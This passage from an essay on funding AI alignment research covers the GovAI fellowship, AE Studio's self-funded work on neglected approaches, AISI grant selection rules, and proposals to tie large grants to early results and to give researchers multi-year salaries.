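Fellowships let outsiders try the field with less commitment. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a January-to-April programme that gave people from varied disciplines a research project and an expert supervisor. Some chose subjects entirely new to them. The fellowship covers AI governance (laws, institutions and policy) rather than technical alignment. A list of completed projects also cannot show whether the fellows did better work than they would have otherwise.

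In 2026, the Foresight Institute, which supported the work on self-other overlap, invited applications through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* for grants, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

AE Studio, which has more than 160 staff, funds much of its research into overlooked ideas with profits from its consulting business. It turned to alignment after concluding that brain-computer interfaces, its earlier interest, would not arrive soon enough to help. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 people work full-time on AE Studio's alignment programme, which gives priority to methods that make models both safer and more capable.

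AE Studio funds its own research, so it doesn't need approval from panels that mark down very novel proposals. But an idea may be neglected because it is bad. Karnofsky warned that funders who back exciting, overlooked projects without understanding them deeply will tend to pick ones that others rejected for good reasons. The programme's best-known result, self-other overlap, has not yet shown that neglect was a useful guide to which ideas were worth pursuing.

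### Choices the evidence favours

The evidence supports funding many different projects more than it supports funding combinations of distant fields for their own sake. The Alignment Project takes this approach with 60 projects. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a major advance, the chance of at least one would be 70 per cent. A single large organisation making the same number of attempts would do as well only if its research areas were just as independent. It may be the better choice, though, for work that needs expensive computing or access to the newest models.

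Funders should also pair newcomers with people who know alignment and machine learning. AISI, for example, offers its grant holders an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. The evidence for pairing is indirect, mostly from the success of papers with a conventional core and from graduate admissions, but it would cost funders little.

AISI's selection rules look less favourable to unusual ideas. Panels tend to mark down extremely novel proposals, and asking for feasibility and actionability at the first stage could remove them before any specialist reads them closely. AISI could give each assessor one champion vote for the shortlist. Coefficient Giving's approval rule already gives more weight to individual enthusiasm, but its staff may be enthusiastic about the same ideas.

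Large grants could depend more on early research results. Resolution's extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, which reflect the organisation's growth but not whether its ideas work. A funder could instead release money for an approach once it passes a demanding test, such as beating the kind of random baseline that sparse autoencoders did poorly against. For debate, the test might be whether several rounds of argument train better models than a single criticism does.

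Howard Hughes appointments last five years, which is longer than some alignment funders think they have. These funders could still promise three years of salary and let researchers change projects when an idea fails. Someone who left another field to try a borrowed method would then not lose their job if the method failed.
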